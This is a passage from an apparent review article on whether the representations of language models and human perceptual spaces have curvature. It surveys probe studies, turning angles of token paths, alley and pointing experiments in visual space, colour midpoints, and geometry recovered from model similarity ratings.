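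In another experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value, so the activations left the curve for a fixed standard deviation and later rejoined it. Artificially moving the activations in a straight line from their average at a mean of 300 to their average at 700 also takes them off this curve and makes the predictions too spread out. In this task, a single direction describes the mean well locally but poorly over the whole range. The task is narrow, though, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether ordinary language produces similar curves.

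### Surfaces that could have intrinsic curvature

When the mean and standard deviation both vary, the activations can form a surface, which could have intrinsic curvature. Sarfati and colleagues could not rebuild this surface by adding the two curves. Karkada and colleagues describe the representations of places as curved sheets. Both descriptions concern how the surfaces sit in the larger space, not their intrinsic curvature.

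Modell's theorem gives a way to predict a surface's intrinsic curvature. If the theorem's conditions hold, the surface inherits the distances of the concept it represents. A flat map of the United States would produce an intrinsically flat sheet, however much the sheet bends. Cities across the whole Earth would produce a sphere if the relevant distance is measured along the ground.

One natural way to measure the distance between two normal distributions is by how easily samples can tell them apart. A change in the mean from 500 to 510 is much easier to detect when the standard deviation is 20 than when it is 200. The Fisher information metric formalises this idea, and under it the normal distributions form a hyperbolic plane, which has constant negative curvature. If Llama's activations preserved these distances, the surface they form would have the same curvature. Training could therefore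 produce constant curvature for a particular concept, even if the curvature of the whole activation space varies. Checking this would require measuring distances along the surface and estimating its curvature in several regions.

### When bending limits a linear probe

A linear probe works with straight-line positions, so bending can bring two groups of activations closer together than their distance along a surface suggests. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate the effect for a sphere of radius R. If the centres of two groups are r apart along the surface, the straight line between them has length

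2R sin(r/2R),

which never exceeds 2R. Suppose the points in each group scatter around their centre with standard deviation s, measured along that line. When the groups are small compared with the sphere, the probe's score cannot rise much above Φ(√2 R/s). The score is the chance of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit is 0.998 if the radius is twice the scatter, 0.92 if they are equal, and 0.76 if the radius is half the scatter. Bending therefore matters only when the noise is about as large as the radius. Straight lines across a circle shorten in exactly the same way, so a shape doesn't need intrinsic curvature to have this effect.

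Hai and Li also probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named the attribute, linear probes scored 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, so there was no shortfall for curvature to explain. When only 30% of sentences named it, scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, but the missing information alone limits any probe to about 0.755, whatever the geometry. Hai and Li describe curvature in real models as a "bounded, qualitative correction" and do not measure its size.

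Nonlinear probes can follow a bent surface, so they provide an indirect check for curvature. In 72 comparisons on real activations, one type never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005. A small neural network exceeded that margin four times, by at most 0.035 over the linear probe, but was usually slightly worse. This is only weak evidence that the surfaces are nearly flat. In simulations on a known sphere, nonlinear probes also recovered none of the loss, because noise in every direction had already blurred the positions. The test also used pairs of explicit labels, such as "man" and "woman", which are much easier to separate than neighbouring values on a curve.

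### The paths of token sequences

Other research follows activations from one token to the next within a text and measures the turning angle between consecutive steps, which is another kind of extrinsic bending. The angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it reverses. Random points give about 120 degrees because each step starts where the previous one ended, so consecutive steps tend to point in opposite directions.

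Hosseini and Fedorenko reported in 2023 that language models straighten these paths. According to the summary in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026), the angles are near chance in early layers and smallest in the middle layers, particularly for predictable text. The proposed reason, which comes from vision research, is that a system can predict the next point on a straight path by extending the last step.

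If this is right, a sharper turn should go with a less certain prediction. King and colleagues averaged three recent turning angles at each token and compared the result with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. The two were positively correlated in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, most strongly near the layers with the straightest paths (around layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL). The correlation peaked at only 0.15, so the angle accounts for about 2% of the variation in uncertainty.

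Two further results suggest that the link is more than a coincidence. In Pythia, the angles fell and the correlation rose at about the same point, 0.7% of the way through training. When King and colleagues trained small models with a penalty on turning angles, the models became modestly more certain, and their overall prediction loss did not get worse.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* examines how straightening changes with context in Gemma 2 27B. It measures straightening as the average turning angle in the first layer minus the average in a later one. For stories, straightening peaked in layers 15–25 and decreased when the researchers shuffled the tokens. In a second task, they placed 36 unrelated words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. With more context, the model gave higher scores to words that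 were valid next steps, and the paths became straighter. The correlation between straightening and these scores was 0.99, but it was calculated from averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise with context would be strongly correlated.

The pattern was less consistent when prompts consisted of separate questions and answers. Paths straightened only where the prompt repeated a fixed template, and the changes did not correspond to whether the model solved the task.

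## How have psychologists tested whether perceptual space has constant curvature?

Psychologists cannot observe a perceptual space directly, so they infer its geometry from people's adjustments and their judgements of distance and similarity. Distance in such a space represents how far apart things look or how different they seem. The oldest tests concern visual space, in which we see objects laid out around us.

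### The alley experiments

In experiments published in 1913, Blumenfeld asked people in a dark room to arrange small flames into two rows running away from them. The farthest pair stayed in place, and the others could move only sideways. In the parallel-alley task, observers adjusted the flames until the rows looked straight and parallel. In the distance-alley task, they adjusted each pair until its gap looked as wide as that of the farthest pair. Erkelens (2015), in *The Perspective Structure of Visual Space*, averaged Blumenfeld's tabulated data for the four observers who completed both tasks. All four made the distance alley wider than the parallel alley. The parallel alley was almost straight, while the distance alley curved outwards, mainly at the nearest pairs.

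In a flat space, parallel lines stay the same distance apart, so the two tasks should give the same result, but in a curved space they should differ. Two lines that leave a common base line at right angles converge on a sphere, as meridians do from the equator to the pole, and spread apart in hyperbolic space. Luneburg, who developed a theory of visual space in the 1940s, assumed that the parallel rows were lines of this kind, with the base line running from left to right through the observer. If visual space is hyperbolic, these rows spread apart with distance. Since both alleys end at the same farthest lights, the parallel alley must be narrower near the observer, as Blumenfeld found.

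Eschenburg (1980), in *Is Binocular Visual Space Constantly Curved?*, derives the predicted settings from the geometry of right-angled triangles. Let r be a light's apparent distance from the observer and φ its angle from straight ahead. For curvature −1, sinh r sin φ is the same for all lights in a distance alley, and tanh r sin φ is the same for all lights in a parallel alley. On a sphere, sin and tan replace sinh and tanh. In a flat space, r sin φ is constant in both alleys. Suppose the farthest lights appear at distance 1, each 10 degrees from straight ahead. The table gives the predicted angle for a light that appears half as far away.

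| Visual space | Parallel alley | Distance alley |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical, +1 | 29.7° | 17.7° |
| Flat | 20.3° | 20.3° |
| Hyperbolic, −1 | 16.6° | 23.1° |

The same rules provide a test of whether the curvature is constant. Write φ₀ and r₀ for the angle and apparent distance of the farthest lights, and φ_d and φ_p for the angles of a nearer light in the distance and parallel alleys. For curvature −1,

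(sin² φ_d − sin² φ₀) / (sin² φ_p − sin² φ₀) = cosh² r₀.

In the example the ratio is 2.38, and it would be the same for a nearer light at any distance and for wider or narrower alleys, as long as the farthest lights appeared equally far away. Eschenburg proves the converse, that if the ratio stays the same in all these cases, the curvature is constant, given Luneburg's interpretation of the parallel rows. A single gap between two alleys shows only the sign of the curvature, and only if one assumes that the curvature is constant.

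### What free mobility adds

Luneburg argued that visual space has constant curvature by assuming free mobility, which means that figures can move without changing size or shape. This is possible only in a space of constant curvature. In visual space, free mobility means that for any triangle of lights seen nearby, some arrangement of lights farther away would look exactly the same size and shape. If curvature is constant, the gap between Blumenfeld's alleys rules out a Euclidean space and the direction of the gap rules out a spherical one, leaving only a hyperbolic space.

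The argument for a hyperbolic space depends on free mobility, because without it the curvature could vary from place to place. Suppes (1977), in *Is Visual Space Euclidean?*, pointed out that Luneburg had not seriously tested the consequences of this assumption, and knew of no experiment that had used free mobility to investigate visual space. Eschenburg found no convincing theoretical argument for constant curvature and no systematic test of it, although every experiment that estimated the theory's coefficients had assumed it.

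### Pointing from one place to another

Testing whether curvature is constant requires measuring it in more than one region. Koenderink and colleagues (2000), in *Direct measurement of the curvature of visual space*, measured it outdoors using equilateral triangles with sides 2 to 20 metres long. The observer stayed at the centre of the triangle and turned a pointer at one corner until it seemed to point at another corner, a method called exocentric pointing. Two such settings at a corner give its angle, and the researchers can add up the three angles.

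The amount by which the sum of a triangle's angles exceeds 180 degrees, in radians, equals the average curvature multiplied by the triangle's area. For example, an excess of 30 degrees (0.524 radians) over an area of 10 square metres would mean an average curvature of 0.052 per square metre, like that of a sphere with a radius of 4.4 metres. Koenderink's team found excesses and deficits of up to 30 degrees. The curvature was positive near the observer, negative farther away, and zero at very large distances, which is impossible in a space of constant curvature.

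Random error is unlikely to explain differences this large. In a later experiment with the same method, the observers' average settings had standard errors of 1.9 to 2.8 degrees. If six settings had errors of that size, the sum of the angles would typically be off by 5 to 7 degrees.

That later experiment raised the more basic problem of whether visual space has geodesics at all. In *Exocentric pointing in depth*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2008) placed a pointer and a target at different distances, between 1 and 32 metres from the observer, then swapped them. If visual space has geodesics, pointing from A to B and from B to A should show the direction of the same curve at each end. The five observers mostly aimed the pointer too far away from themselves when it was nearer than the target, and aimed it too far towards themselves when it was farther.

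The researchers drew a cubic, the simplest smooth curve that matched both directions. A geodesic in a space like Luneburg's should correspond to an arc that bends only one way. A cubic bends only one way if the two settings deviate to the same side of the straight line, by amounts that differ by less than a factor of two. But 91% of the curves were S-shaped. Koenderink and colleagues compare the result to a city with one-way streets, where the route from A to B differs from the route back. If no single geodesic joins two points, visual space has no curvature in the usual sense, constant or varying.

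The 2008 results also differed from the earlier ones in showing no marked change between near and far distances. Koenderink and colleagues suggest this may be because, in the 2000 experiment, they made the targets larger at greater distances but did not enlarge the pointer. The earlier change from positive to negative curvature may therefore have depended partly on the equipment.

### Results that change with the task

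The measured geometry depends on the task. Neilson, Neilson and Bye (2018), in *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception*, review experiments in which Cuijpers, Kappers and Koenderink asked people to turn bars until they looked parallel. The curvature calculated from these settings was zero everywhere in the horizontal plane at eye height, whereas pointing had given both positive and negative curvature there. In a similar experiment, people lined bars up with each other, and the geometry calculated from the parallel bars could not describe the results.

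Results also vary with location and observer. Eschenburg reports that Battro and colleagues repeated the alley experiments in large open fields and found that even the sign of the curvature could change with the area in view. Observers in the 2008 pointing experiment showed the same general pattern, but the size of their errors differed markedly.

In *Differentiating between Affine and Perspective-Based Models for the Geometry of Visual Space* (2018), Wagner, Hatfield and colleagues asked people to estimate the angles of squares on the ground. The estimates added up to less than 360 degrees for every square except the nearest, and the sum fell as the squares got farther away. Taken literally, this suggests negative curvature, since the angles of any four-sided figure in a flat space add up to 360 degrees. But people gave their estimates as numbers, and a tendency to underestimate angles would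 have the same effect.

Some evidence favours constant curvature. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2002), in *Pappus in optical space*, tested a condition that involves straight lines but no distances or angles. If three points on one line are joined crosswise to three points on another, the three places where the joining lines cross should also lie on a line. Every space of constant curvature satisfies this condition, and people's settings satisfied it with few exceptions. However, the condition presupposes that two points determine a single line, which the 2008 experiment contradicts.

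### Matching tasks

Blumenfeld's observers moved lights until two things looked equal, so they never had to state a distance in metres. In the general form of this matching task, which Suppes describes, the experimenter fixes points a, b and c, and the observer adjusts d until the distance from c to d looks the same as the distance from a to b. The researcher then checks whether points in a given kind of space could satisfy all the equalities the observer produced. Unlike numerical ratings, matching does not require researchers to assume that a rating of 8 means twice the difference of a rating of 4. The observer's settings still contain errors, so a mismatch between the settings and a geometry counts against that geometry only if it is larger than the observer's usual variation.

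Matches can reveal the sign of the curvature. In one of the experiments that Eschenburg analyses, two lights lie on a circle whose points all appear equally far from the observer, and a third can move along a nearer circle. The observer adjusts the third light until it looks as far from the first as the second does. Let ψ₁ be the difference in direction between the first and second lights, and ψ₂ the difference between the first and third. In any space of constant curvature,

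cos ψ₁ = M cos ψ₂ + N,

where M and N stay the same for a given pair of circles. Repeating the match with different values of ψ₁ gives M and N, and with them the ratio N² / ((N − 1)² − M²). The ratio is 1 in a flat space, larger in a hyperbolic one and smaller in a spherical one.

An observer can also adjust an item to lie midway between two others. These midpoints are particularly useful because the length of a triangle's median depends on curvature.

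### Halfway between two colours

In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, Ennis and Zaidi (2019) used midpoints to study colour. Four observers saw three rectangles on a screen and used a joystick to change the colour of the middle one. Their task was to find the colours that seemed equally similar to both outer rectangles, then choose from these the one most similar to both.

The outer colours came from the corners of a quadrilateral in a plane of equally bright colours. Observers first set the midpoint of each side. Then, for each pair of opposite sides, they set the point halfway between the two midpoints they had chosen. According to Varignon's theorem, these last two points should coincide. If vectors a, b, c and d represent the corners, the midpoints of two opposite sides are (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2, and the point halfway between them is (a + b + c + d)/4. Starting from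 the other two sides gives the same point.

The theorem requires only an affine geometry, which defines straight lines, parallel lines and ratios of lengths along a line, but not angles or ratios of lengths in different directions. Stretching a drawing sideways leaves its affine geometry unchanged.

In all but one case, the two final midpoints were clearly different colours. The settings therefore did not fit an affine space, or a Euclidean one, which has all the affine properties and more. Ennis and Zaidi then asked the same observers to judge how much the outer colours differed from red to green and from blue to yellow, and to choose a colour halfway along both intervals. The two final midpoints now coincided for every observer. They also coincided for four smaller squares, and shining coloured light over the display had no appreciable effect on the midpoints of the sides.

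Ennis and Zaidi conclude that similarity between colours has an affine structure when people think in terms of these opposing pairs. They don't claim that this structure is Euclidean, because observers never had to compare a difference in one direction with a difference in another.

The new instructions may explain much of the success. An observer who can consistently halve a red-green interval and a blue-yellow interval is averaging two coordinates, and averages always satisfy Varignon's theorem. The test can also miss curvature. On a sphere or in hyperbolic space, the two final midpoints usually differ, but they coincide if the figure looks the same after a half-turn about its centre. The large square and diamond had this symmetry on the colour diagram. If they also roughly had it in perceptual space, constant curvature could have gone unnoticed. The failure under the original instructions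 is harder to reconcile with a flat space, although people with no fixed idea of similarity might also give inconsistent midpoints.

### Small and large colour differences

A different approach builds a geometry from the smallest differences people can see. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) tested eight people. On each trial, they showed a person three objects, two of them the same colour, and asked which was the odd one out. Each person completed about 6,000 trials for the main analysis and another 6,000 to check it. The researchers fitted a model in which the noise in colour perception varies smoothly from one colour to the next. They defined the threshold as the colour difference at which people chose correctly two-thirds of the time, and could use the model to calculate it in any direction around any colour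 in the plane.

The thresholds around each colour form an approximate ellipse. Counting every point on the ellipse as one unit from its centre gives a rule for measuring short distances near that colour, which Hong and colleagues describe as a locally Euclidean metric. Such a metric is compatible with any curvature, since all smooth spaces are nearly flat close up. The ellipses were smallest near grey and tended to point towards it, but this variation does not establish curvature. The space is flat if some change of coordinates could turn all the ellipses into equal circles, and curved otherwise.

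Hong and colleagues did not measure larger differences. They cite earlier work on these, including work by Ennis and Zaidi, in which judgements did not fit a single Euclidean space. One proposed explanation is that the difference between two distant colours is the length of the geodesic between them, the path that crosses the fewest thresholds. Colour space could then be Euclidean locally but curved overall. Hong and colleagues have the measurements to test this idea in their plane but have not yet done so. They also point out that the shortest path between two equally bright colours might pass through brighter or darker ones, so a full test needs all three dimensions of colour.

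### Fitting choices at different curvatures

Similarity choices can also test curvature without any adjustments. In *Geometric analysis of perceptual spaces*, Victor and Conte (2025) report experiments in five domains, ranging from coloured textures to the names of common animals. Each domain had 37 items and 11 or 12 participants, who each spent about ten hours on it. On each trial, a participant saw one item surrounded by eight others and clicked the eight in order of similarity to it. Each ranking gives 28 comparisons, such as whether an owl is more like a mouse or an elephant.

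The analysis places the items in a space and assumes that people compare distances with some random noise. The arrangement then predicts how often they will make each choice. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.87 to a choice that someone made four times out of five. The average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the prediction fits, is

(4 log₂ 0.87 + log₂ 0.13)/5 = −0.749.

The highest possible value for these five choices is −0.722, which occurs when the predicted probability is exactly 0.8. Victor and Conte averaged such values over all the choices and looked for the arrangement with the highest average. They then projected the best flat arrangement onto spherical and hyperbolic surfaces with a range of curvatures and recalculated the likelihood.

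Curvature did not improve the fit in any of the five domains, whether the space had two dimensions or seven. The domains differed mainly in how the items clustered. A separate experiment with 25 black-and-white textures also found no evidence of overall curvature in spaces of two to five dimensions.

These results are evidence against a strong, uniform curvature, but they don't show that the spaces are flat. Each fit used a single curvature for the whole space, so positive curvature in one region could have offset negative curvature in another. The curved fits for the five domains also started from the best flat arrangement, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

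Victor and Conte give an example of how conclusions about curvature depend on the assumed distances. Suppose that items A and B each lie at distance a from a neutral item, in directions at right angles. The distance c between A and B is 1.41a in a flat space, less on a sphere and more in a hyperbolic space. Because c is larger than a in all three cases, knowing which distance is larger doesn't distinguish them. Even an exact value of c is ambiguous, because people may add up differences along the two directions, as a walker adds up blocks in a street grid. In that case c is 2a, which could be mistaken for a sign of negative curvature. Victor and Conte conclude that distinguishing these cases requires midpoints as well as numerical distances.

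The fitted space also depends on what people are asked to judge. When people ranked the textures by brightness instead of similarity, the space stretched along the brightness direction and shrank along another, but it still had more than one dimension. Victor and Conte leave open whether people have one space that each task transforms, or a different geometry for each task.

### Do settings measure perception or its relation to the physical world?

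In the alley and pointing experiments, instructions such as "make these rows parallel" refer to how things look, but the experimenters measure physical positions and angles. Erkelens (2015), in *The extent of visual space inferred from perspective angles*, argues that these measurements may show only how visual space relates to physical space, not the geometry of visual space itself.

As an alternative to Luneburg's theory, Erkelens proposes a flat visual space in which physically parallel lines meet at a finite distance v. Wagner and colleagues write a mapping of this kind as

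x′ = xv/(y + v) and y′ = yv/(y + v),

where x is a point's distance to the side and y its distance ahead. With v = 6 metres, a point 6 metres ahead and 0.7 metres to the side appears 3 metres ahead and 0.35 metres to the side. Straight lines remain straight, but parallel rails converge. To make rows look parallel, an observer has to set them physically farther apart as they recede. Erkelens's calculations accurately reproduced Blumenfeld's parallel alleys without any curvature.

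The mapping alone cannot explain why the distance alley is wider. Parallel rows in a flat space are also equally spaced, so if both tasks relied on the same flat space, any one-to-one mapping would put the two alleys in the same physical positions. Erkelens therefore also assumes that people judge the gap between two lights from its visual angle and the lights' apparent distance. With that adjustment, the calculations matched the distance alleys too. The difference between the alleys could therefore mean either that a single visual space is curved or that people judge directions and distances in different ways.

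An experiment on a disused railway supports the second possibility. Three people, including Erkelens, used a pair of compasses to show the angle at which the rails seemed to converge. The angles implied that the rails met between 1 and 6 metres away, yet all three were convinced the vanishing point was much farther off. No single space could contain both the angles and the distances they perceived.

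The pointing results are open to a similar objection. Koenderink's team measured the physical angles of the pointer, which may differ from the angles that observers saw. Lines that look straight can be physically curved, so the physical angles of a triangle could add up to more than 180 degrees even if the perceived angles did not. The colour midpoints avoid this problem because Varignon's theorem requires only that two settings coincide, and whether they do doesn't depend on the coordinates the experimenter uses for colour.

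Neilson and colleagues defend a single visual space. They attribute the conflicting results to knowledge that people add to what they see, such as how distance affects apparent size. Wagner objects that separating perception from knowledge is meaningless unless people can report the perceptual part under some condition. Neilson and colleagues concede that there is no unambiguous way to identify such a condition, and instead derive the geometry of visual space from the optics of the eye.

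## How is a geometry recovered from a model's similarity judgements?

Psychologists can map a person's perceptual space using only the person's answers, so their methods also work on models whose activations are private. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends similarity judgements for this purpose and describes earlier experiments on two models trained mostly on text. GPT-4's judgements of colours produced the colour wheel. GPT-3's judgements of musical pitch produced a helix, because similarity fell as tones moved apart but rose again at an octave.

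A wheel and a helix are curves, so they have no intrinsic curvature. Detecting intrinsic curvature in a model's similarity judgements requires more precise information than recovering these shapes, and some of that information can be lost between prompting the model and constructing the map.

### From prompts to a map

Researchers choose a set of items and ask the model to rate how similar each pair is. A typical prompt shows two items and asks for a rating on a fixed scale, with no explanation. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs.

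In an odd-one-out task, the model is given three items and picks the one least like the other two, which marks those two as the most similar pair. The similarity of two items is then the share of triplets containing both in which the model picks the third item. This avoids a rating scale, but with a hundred items there are 161,700 possible triplets to test. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) gave 32 language models a similarity task with triplets of words.

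Researchers then average the answers for both orders of presentation, convert similarities to dissimilarities, and use multidimensional scaling (MDS) to place the items in a space. Metric MDS tries to reproduce the dissimilarities themselves. Non-metric MDS tries to reproduce only their order, so it can replace them with whichever numbers in the same order suit the map best. A common measure of the remaining error, Kruskal's Stress-1, is

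√(Σ(d − t)² / Σd²),

where d is a pair's distance on the map and t is its target.

Analysts usually fit maps with different numbers of dimensions and look for the point where adding more barely reduces the stress. *Object Space is Embodied* (2024) used this kind of analysis to arrive at seven dimensions for people's judgements of mugs. To compare two maps, researchers can use Procrustes analysis, which rotates, shifts and rescales one map until it matches the other as closely as possible. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two tables of similarities directly, without using maps.

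### Four colours, three geometries

Suppose a model rates the similarity of each pair of colours among red, yellow, green and blue from 1 to 9. It gives a 6 to neighbours on the colour wheel, such as red and yellow, and a 3 to the two opposite pairs, red–green and yellow–blue. The geometry we recover depends on how we convert these ratings to distances.

| Distance | Neighbours | Opposites | Ratio | Exact fit |
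|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(9 − rating) | 1.73 | 2.45 | 1.41 | a square in the flat plane |
| 9 − rating | 3 | 6 | 2 | the equator of a sphere |
| −log(rating/9) | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.71 | none |

In the last row, the path from red to green through yellow is 0.81 long, shorter than the direct distance of 1.10. This violates the triangle inequality, so no space of any curvature can contain the four colours at these distances.

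Metric MDS cannot fit the distances in the middle row exactly in flat space. The best-fitting square has sides of 3.62 and diagonals of 5.12, with a stress of 0.17. Non-metric MDS fits a flat square to all three rows with zero stress, because every conversion keeps the neighbours closer than the opposites. The ratings therefore support a ring of colours but provide no evidence about curvature unless we know how the model's ratings relate to distance.

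The limits of the rating scale can also distort the recovered geometry. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which had models rate outcomes from −50 to +50, notes that a bounded scale can compress large magnitudes. Suppose four items form a flat square with sides of 3 and diagonals of 4.24. If the scale stops at 4, the diagonals are recorded as 4, and the ratio of diagonal to side falls from 1.41 to 1.33. A square can have that ratio in the hyperbolic plane but not in the flat plane, so a limited scale can make flat data look negatively curved.

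Analysts also choose the kind of space before they start. Standard MDS uses flat space, though *Neuc-MDS* (2024) lists versions for spheres, hyperbolic spaces and other surfaces. A good fit in flat space shows that the geometry of the judgements is flat only if a curved map with the same number of dimensions fits worse.

### Photographs of rocks

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to rate the similarity of pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. The set had 360 photographs, twelve from each of 30 geological categories, and several models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, rated all 64,620 pairs. For GPT-4o, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model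 gave each one. The other models returned a single whole number.

GPT-4o used the low end of the scale more than people did. A second prompt encouraging middle ratings changed this distribution, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92. Non-metric MDS produced almost the same map from both.

Sanders and colleagues fitted maps with 2 to 12 dimensions but mainly used 8, because an earlier study had chosen 8 for its map of human ratings of the same rocks. They then aligned each model's map with the human map. People had also rated the rocks on seven properties, such as lightness and grain size, and most of the axes were named after these properties. The table shows how strongly some of the aligned axes correlated with the human ones. The last column is from a separate experiment in which people learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories.

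| Source of the map | Lightness | Shininess | Red–green hue | Variation in human sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Human ratings | – | – | – | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 74.4% |

GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the map had ten dimensions instead of eight. Its ratings contained information about hue that the eight-dimensional map had mostly lost. The number of dimensions can therefore determine which properties a model appears to represent.

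To predict how people sorted the rocks, the researchers assumed that people compare each rock with remembered examples. In their model, the similarity between two rocks at distance d on the map is exp(−cd), and the probability of choosing a category depends on the rock's total similarity to that category's examples. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's choices better than the map from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models provide a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which made the human map noisy.

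Qwen's axes had the highest average correlation with the human ones (0.76), but its map predicted sorting less well than the human map did. One likely reason is that the alignment can stretch each axis separately, whereas the sorting model uses the map's original distances. Two maps can therefore have matching axes but differ in which rocks are close together.

The maps describe the geometry of the models' judgements, which the researchers compare with human data. Sanders and colleagues did not examine the activations of the models that gave ratings, although they present the method as a way to probe internal geometry. They suggest that a model shown two pictures in one prompt compares them jointly, which distances between separately computed embeddings would miss. If so, a rating depends on this comparison as well as on how the model represents each rock. Since all the maps were flat, the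 study did not test for curvature.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

A single set of judgements can also mix two kinds of distance. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, with each pair presented in both orders. This required a million comparisons per model, which cost about $160 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They averaged the ratings from the two orders and compared the results with two theoretical distances.

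The numerical distance is approximately 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The edit distance is the number of digits inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one number into the other. The numbers 199 and 200 are almost identical in numerical distance (0.005) but 3 edits apart, while 100 and 200 are far apart in numerical distance (0.5) but only 1 edit apart.

On average, numerical distance explained 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, edit distance 21%, and the two combined 73%. The share for edit distance rose to 31% when the numbers were written in the form str(199), which programmers use to mark text, and fell to 16% with int(199), which marks a whole number. For Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance also explained more of the variation when the numbers were in base four (37%) than in base ten (11%).

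A combination of this kind can be a valid metric, but it makes curvature hard to interpret. Under edit distance, the numbers 11, 12, 22 and 21, in that order, form a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 2. The same proportions placed the four colours on a sphere's equator, but here they come only from counting the digits that differ.

Similarity judgements also failed to predict what some models did in a practical task. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound with a concentration of, for example, 785 parts per million, and offered test tubes containing 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits 37% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.02% of the time, even though edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in its similarity ratings. A map built from GPT-4o's ratings therefore describes how the model answers a vague question about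 similarity, and would be a poor guide to how it compares quantities. Using linear probes, the team found traces of both edit distance and numerical distance in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model whose internals they examined.

### Hyperbolic embeddings and human choices

*Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* (Márton, Sartzetaki et al., 2025) tested whether hyperbolic embeddings predict human judgements better than Euclidean ones. It used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that people made for THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers predicted each choice from the distances between the three objects' embeddings, without asking the models to make any judgements. The predicted odd one out was the object with the largest total distance to the other two.

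They compared three image-text models: CLIP, whose geometry is Euclidean here, and the hyperbolic models MERU and HyCoCLIP. They also compared two embeddings fitted directly to the human choices, the Euclidean SPoSE and their own hyperbolic version, HyPoE. The table gives the percentage of choices each predicted correctly. Guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67.3%.

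| Embedding | Space | Validation set (450,000 triplets) | Test set (15,640 triplets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Euclidean | 51.70 | 54.37 |
| MERU | hyperbolic | 51.52 | 54.60 |
| HyCoCLIP | hyperbolic | 52.25 | 54.51 |
| SPoSE | Euclidean | 63.98 | 64.74 |
| HyPoE | hyperbolic | 64.04 | 65.77 |

Márton and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic geometry may help align models with people, but HyPoE's advantage was only 0.06 points on the larger set. HyPoE was also trained with a penalty on non-zero coordinates about fourteen times weaker than SPoSE's, so it could use more of its 49 dimensions for each object. HyCoCLIP differs from CLIP in its training losses, and its embeddings lie in a region that Kim and colleagues found to be almost flat. The comparison also used a hyperbolic distance for some embeddings and a negative inner product for the others.

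Even without these differences, accuracy would be a weak test of curvature. The prediction rule finds the closest pair among three items and leaves out the third, so only the order of the three distances matters. That order alone cannot distinguish a sphere from a flat space with one more dimension.

SPoSE and HyPoE describe the geometry of human judgements, because they learned only from people's choices. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) likewise describes SPoSE as a compression of human judgements. For CLIP, MERU and HyCoCLIP, the geometry is that of the model's embeddings, and human choices are used to test it.

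*A Geometric Framework for Testing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Structure* (Chen, Stier and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to map people's responses to THINGS images. Hyperbolic maps fit the distances between responses better than Euclidean maps, with lower stress in nearly every brain region, but both preserved the order of the distances about equally well. The lower stress may not mean that the responses have hyperbolic structure, because in Wang and Smith's simulations hyperbolic maps had lower stress even for networks generated in a flat plane.

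### Curvature in judgements of faces

Torbati and colleagues measured curvature in both human judgements of faces and a network's embeddings. They had 2,710 people make odd-one-out choices among 100 computer-generated faces, shown as still images in one condition and as rotating heads in the other. The network was VGG-Face, which recognises faces in still images. The researchers compared the original network with versions trained to predict the human choices in each condition.

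One method builds a neighbour graph from each set of similarities and calculates the Ollivier-Ricci curvature of its links. It then applies Ricci flow, which repeatedly changes the length of every link from d to d(1 − κ), where κ is the link's curvature. In one step, a link of length 1 shrinks to 1/3 if its curvature is 2/3 and grows to 4/3 if its curvature is −1/3. This process contracts tightly connected groups and widens the gaps between them.

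For still images, the distances after Ricci flow had a correlation of 0.63 between people and the trained network, and both sets of distances separated male from female faces. For rotating heads, the correlation was only 0.33, although the network predicted people's choices almost as well as it did for still images (0.69 against 0.72, after correcting for noise in the human data). Ordinary Euclidean and cosine distances gave higher correlations for the rotating heads, 0.54 and 0.43. A network can therefore make similar choices to people even when its neighbour graph is quite different from theirs.

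Torbati and colleagues also conclude that, for rotating heads, the trained network's curvature was closer to the original network's than to that of the human data. Their figures don't clearly support this. The trained network's distribution of curvatures was the same distance, 0.07, from both. On a second measure, based on how heat would spread through the graphs, the trained network was closer to the human data (1.69) than to the original network (1.79).

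The study did not compare the graphs with matched random points. It shows a difference between two patterns of connection, but not that either people or the network have a curved space of faces.

### Tversky's objection

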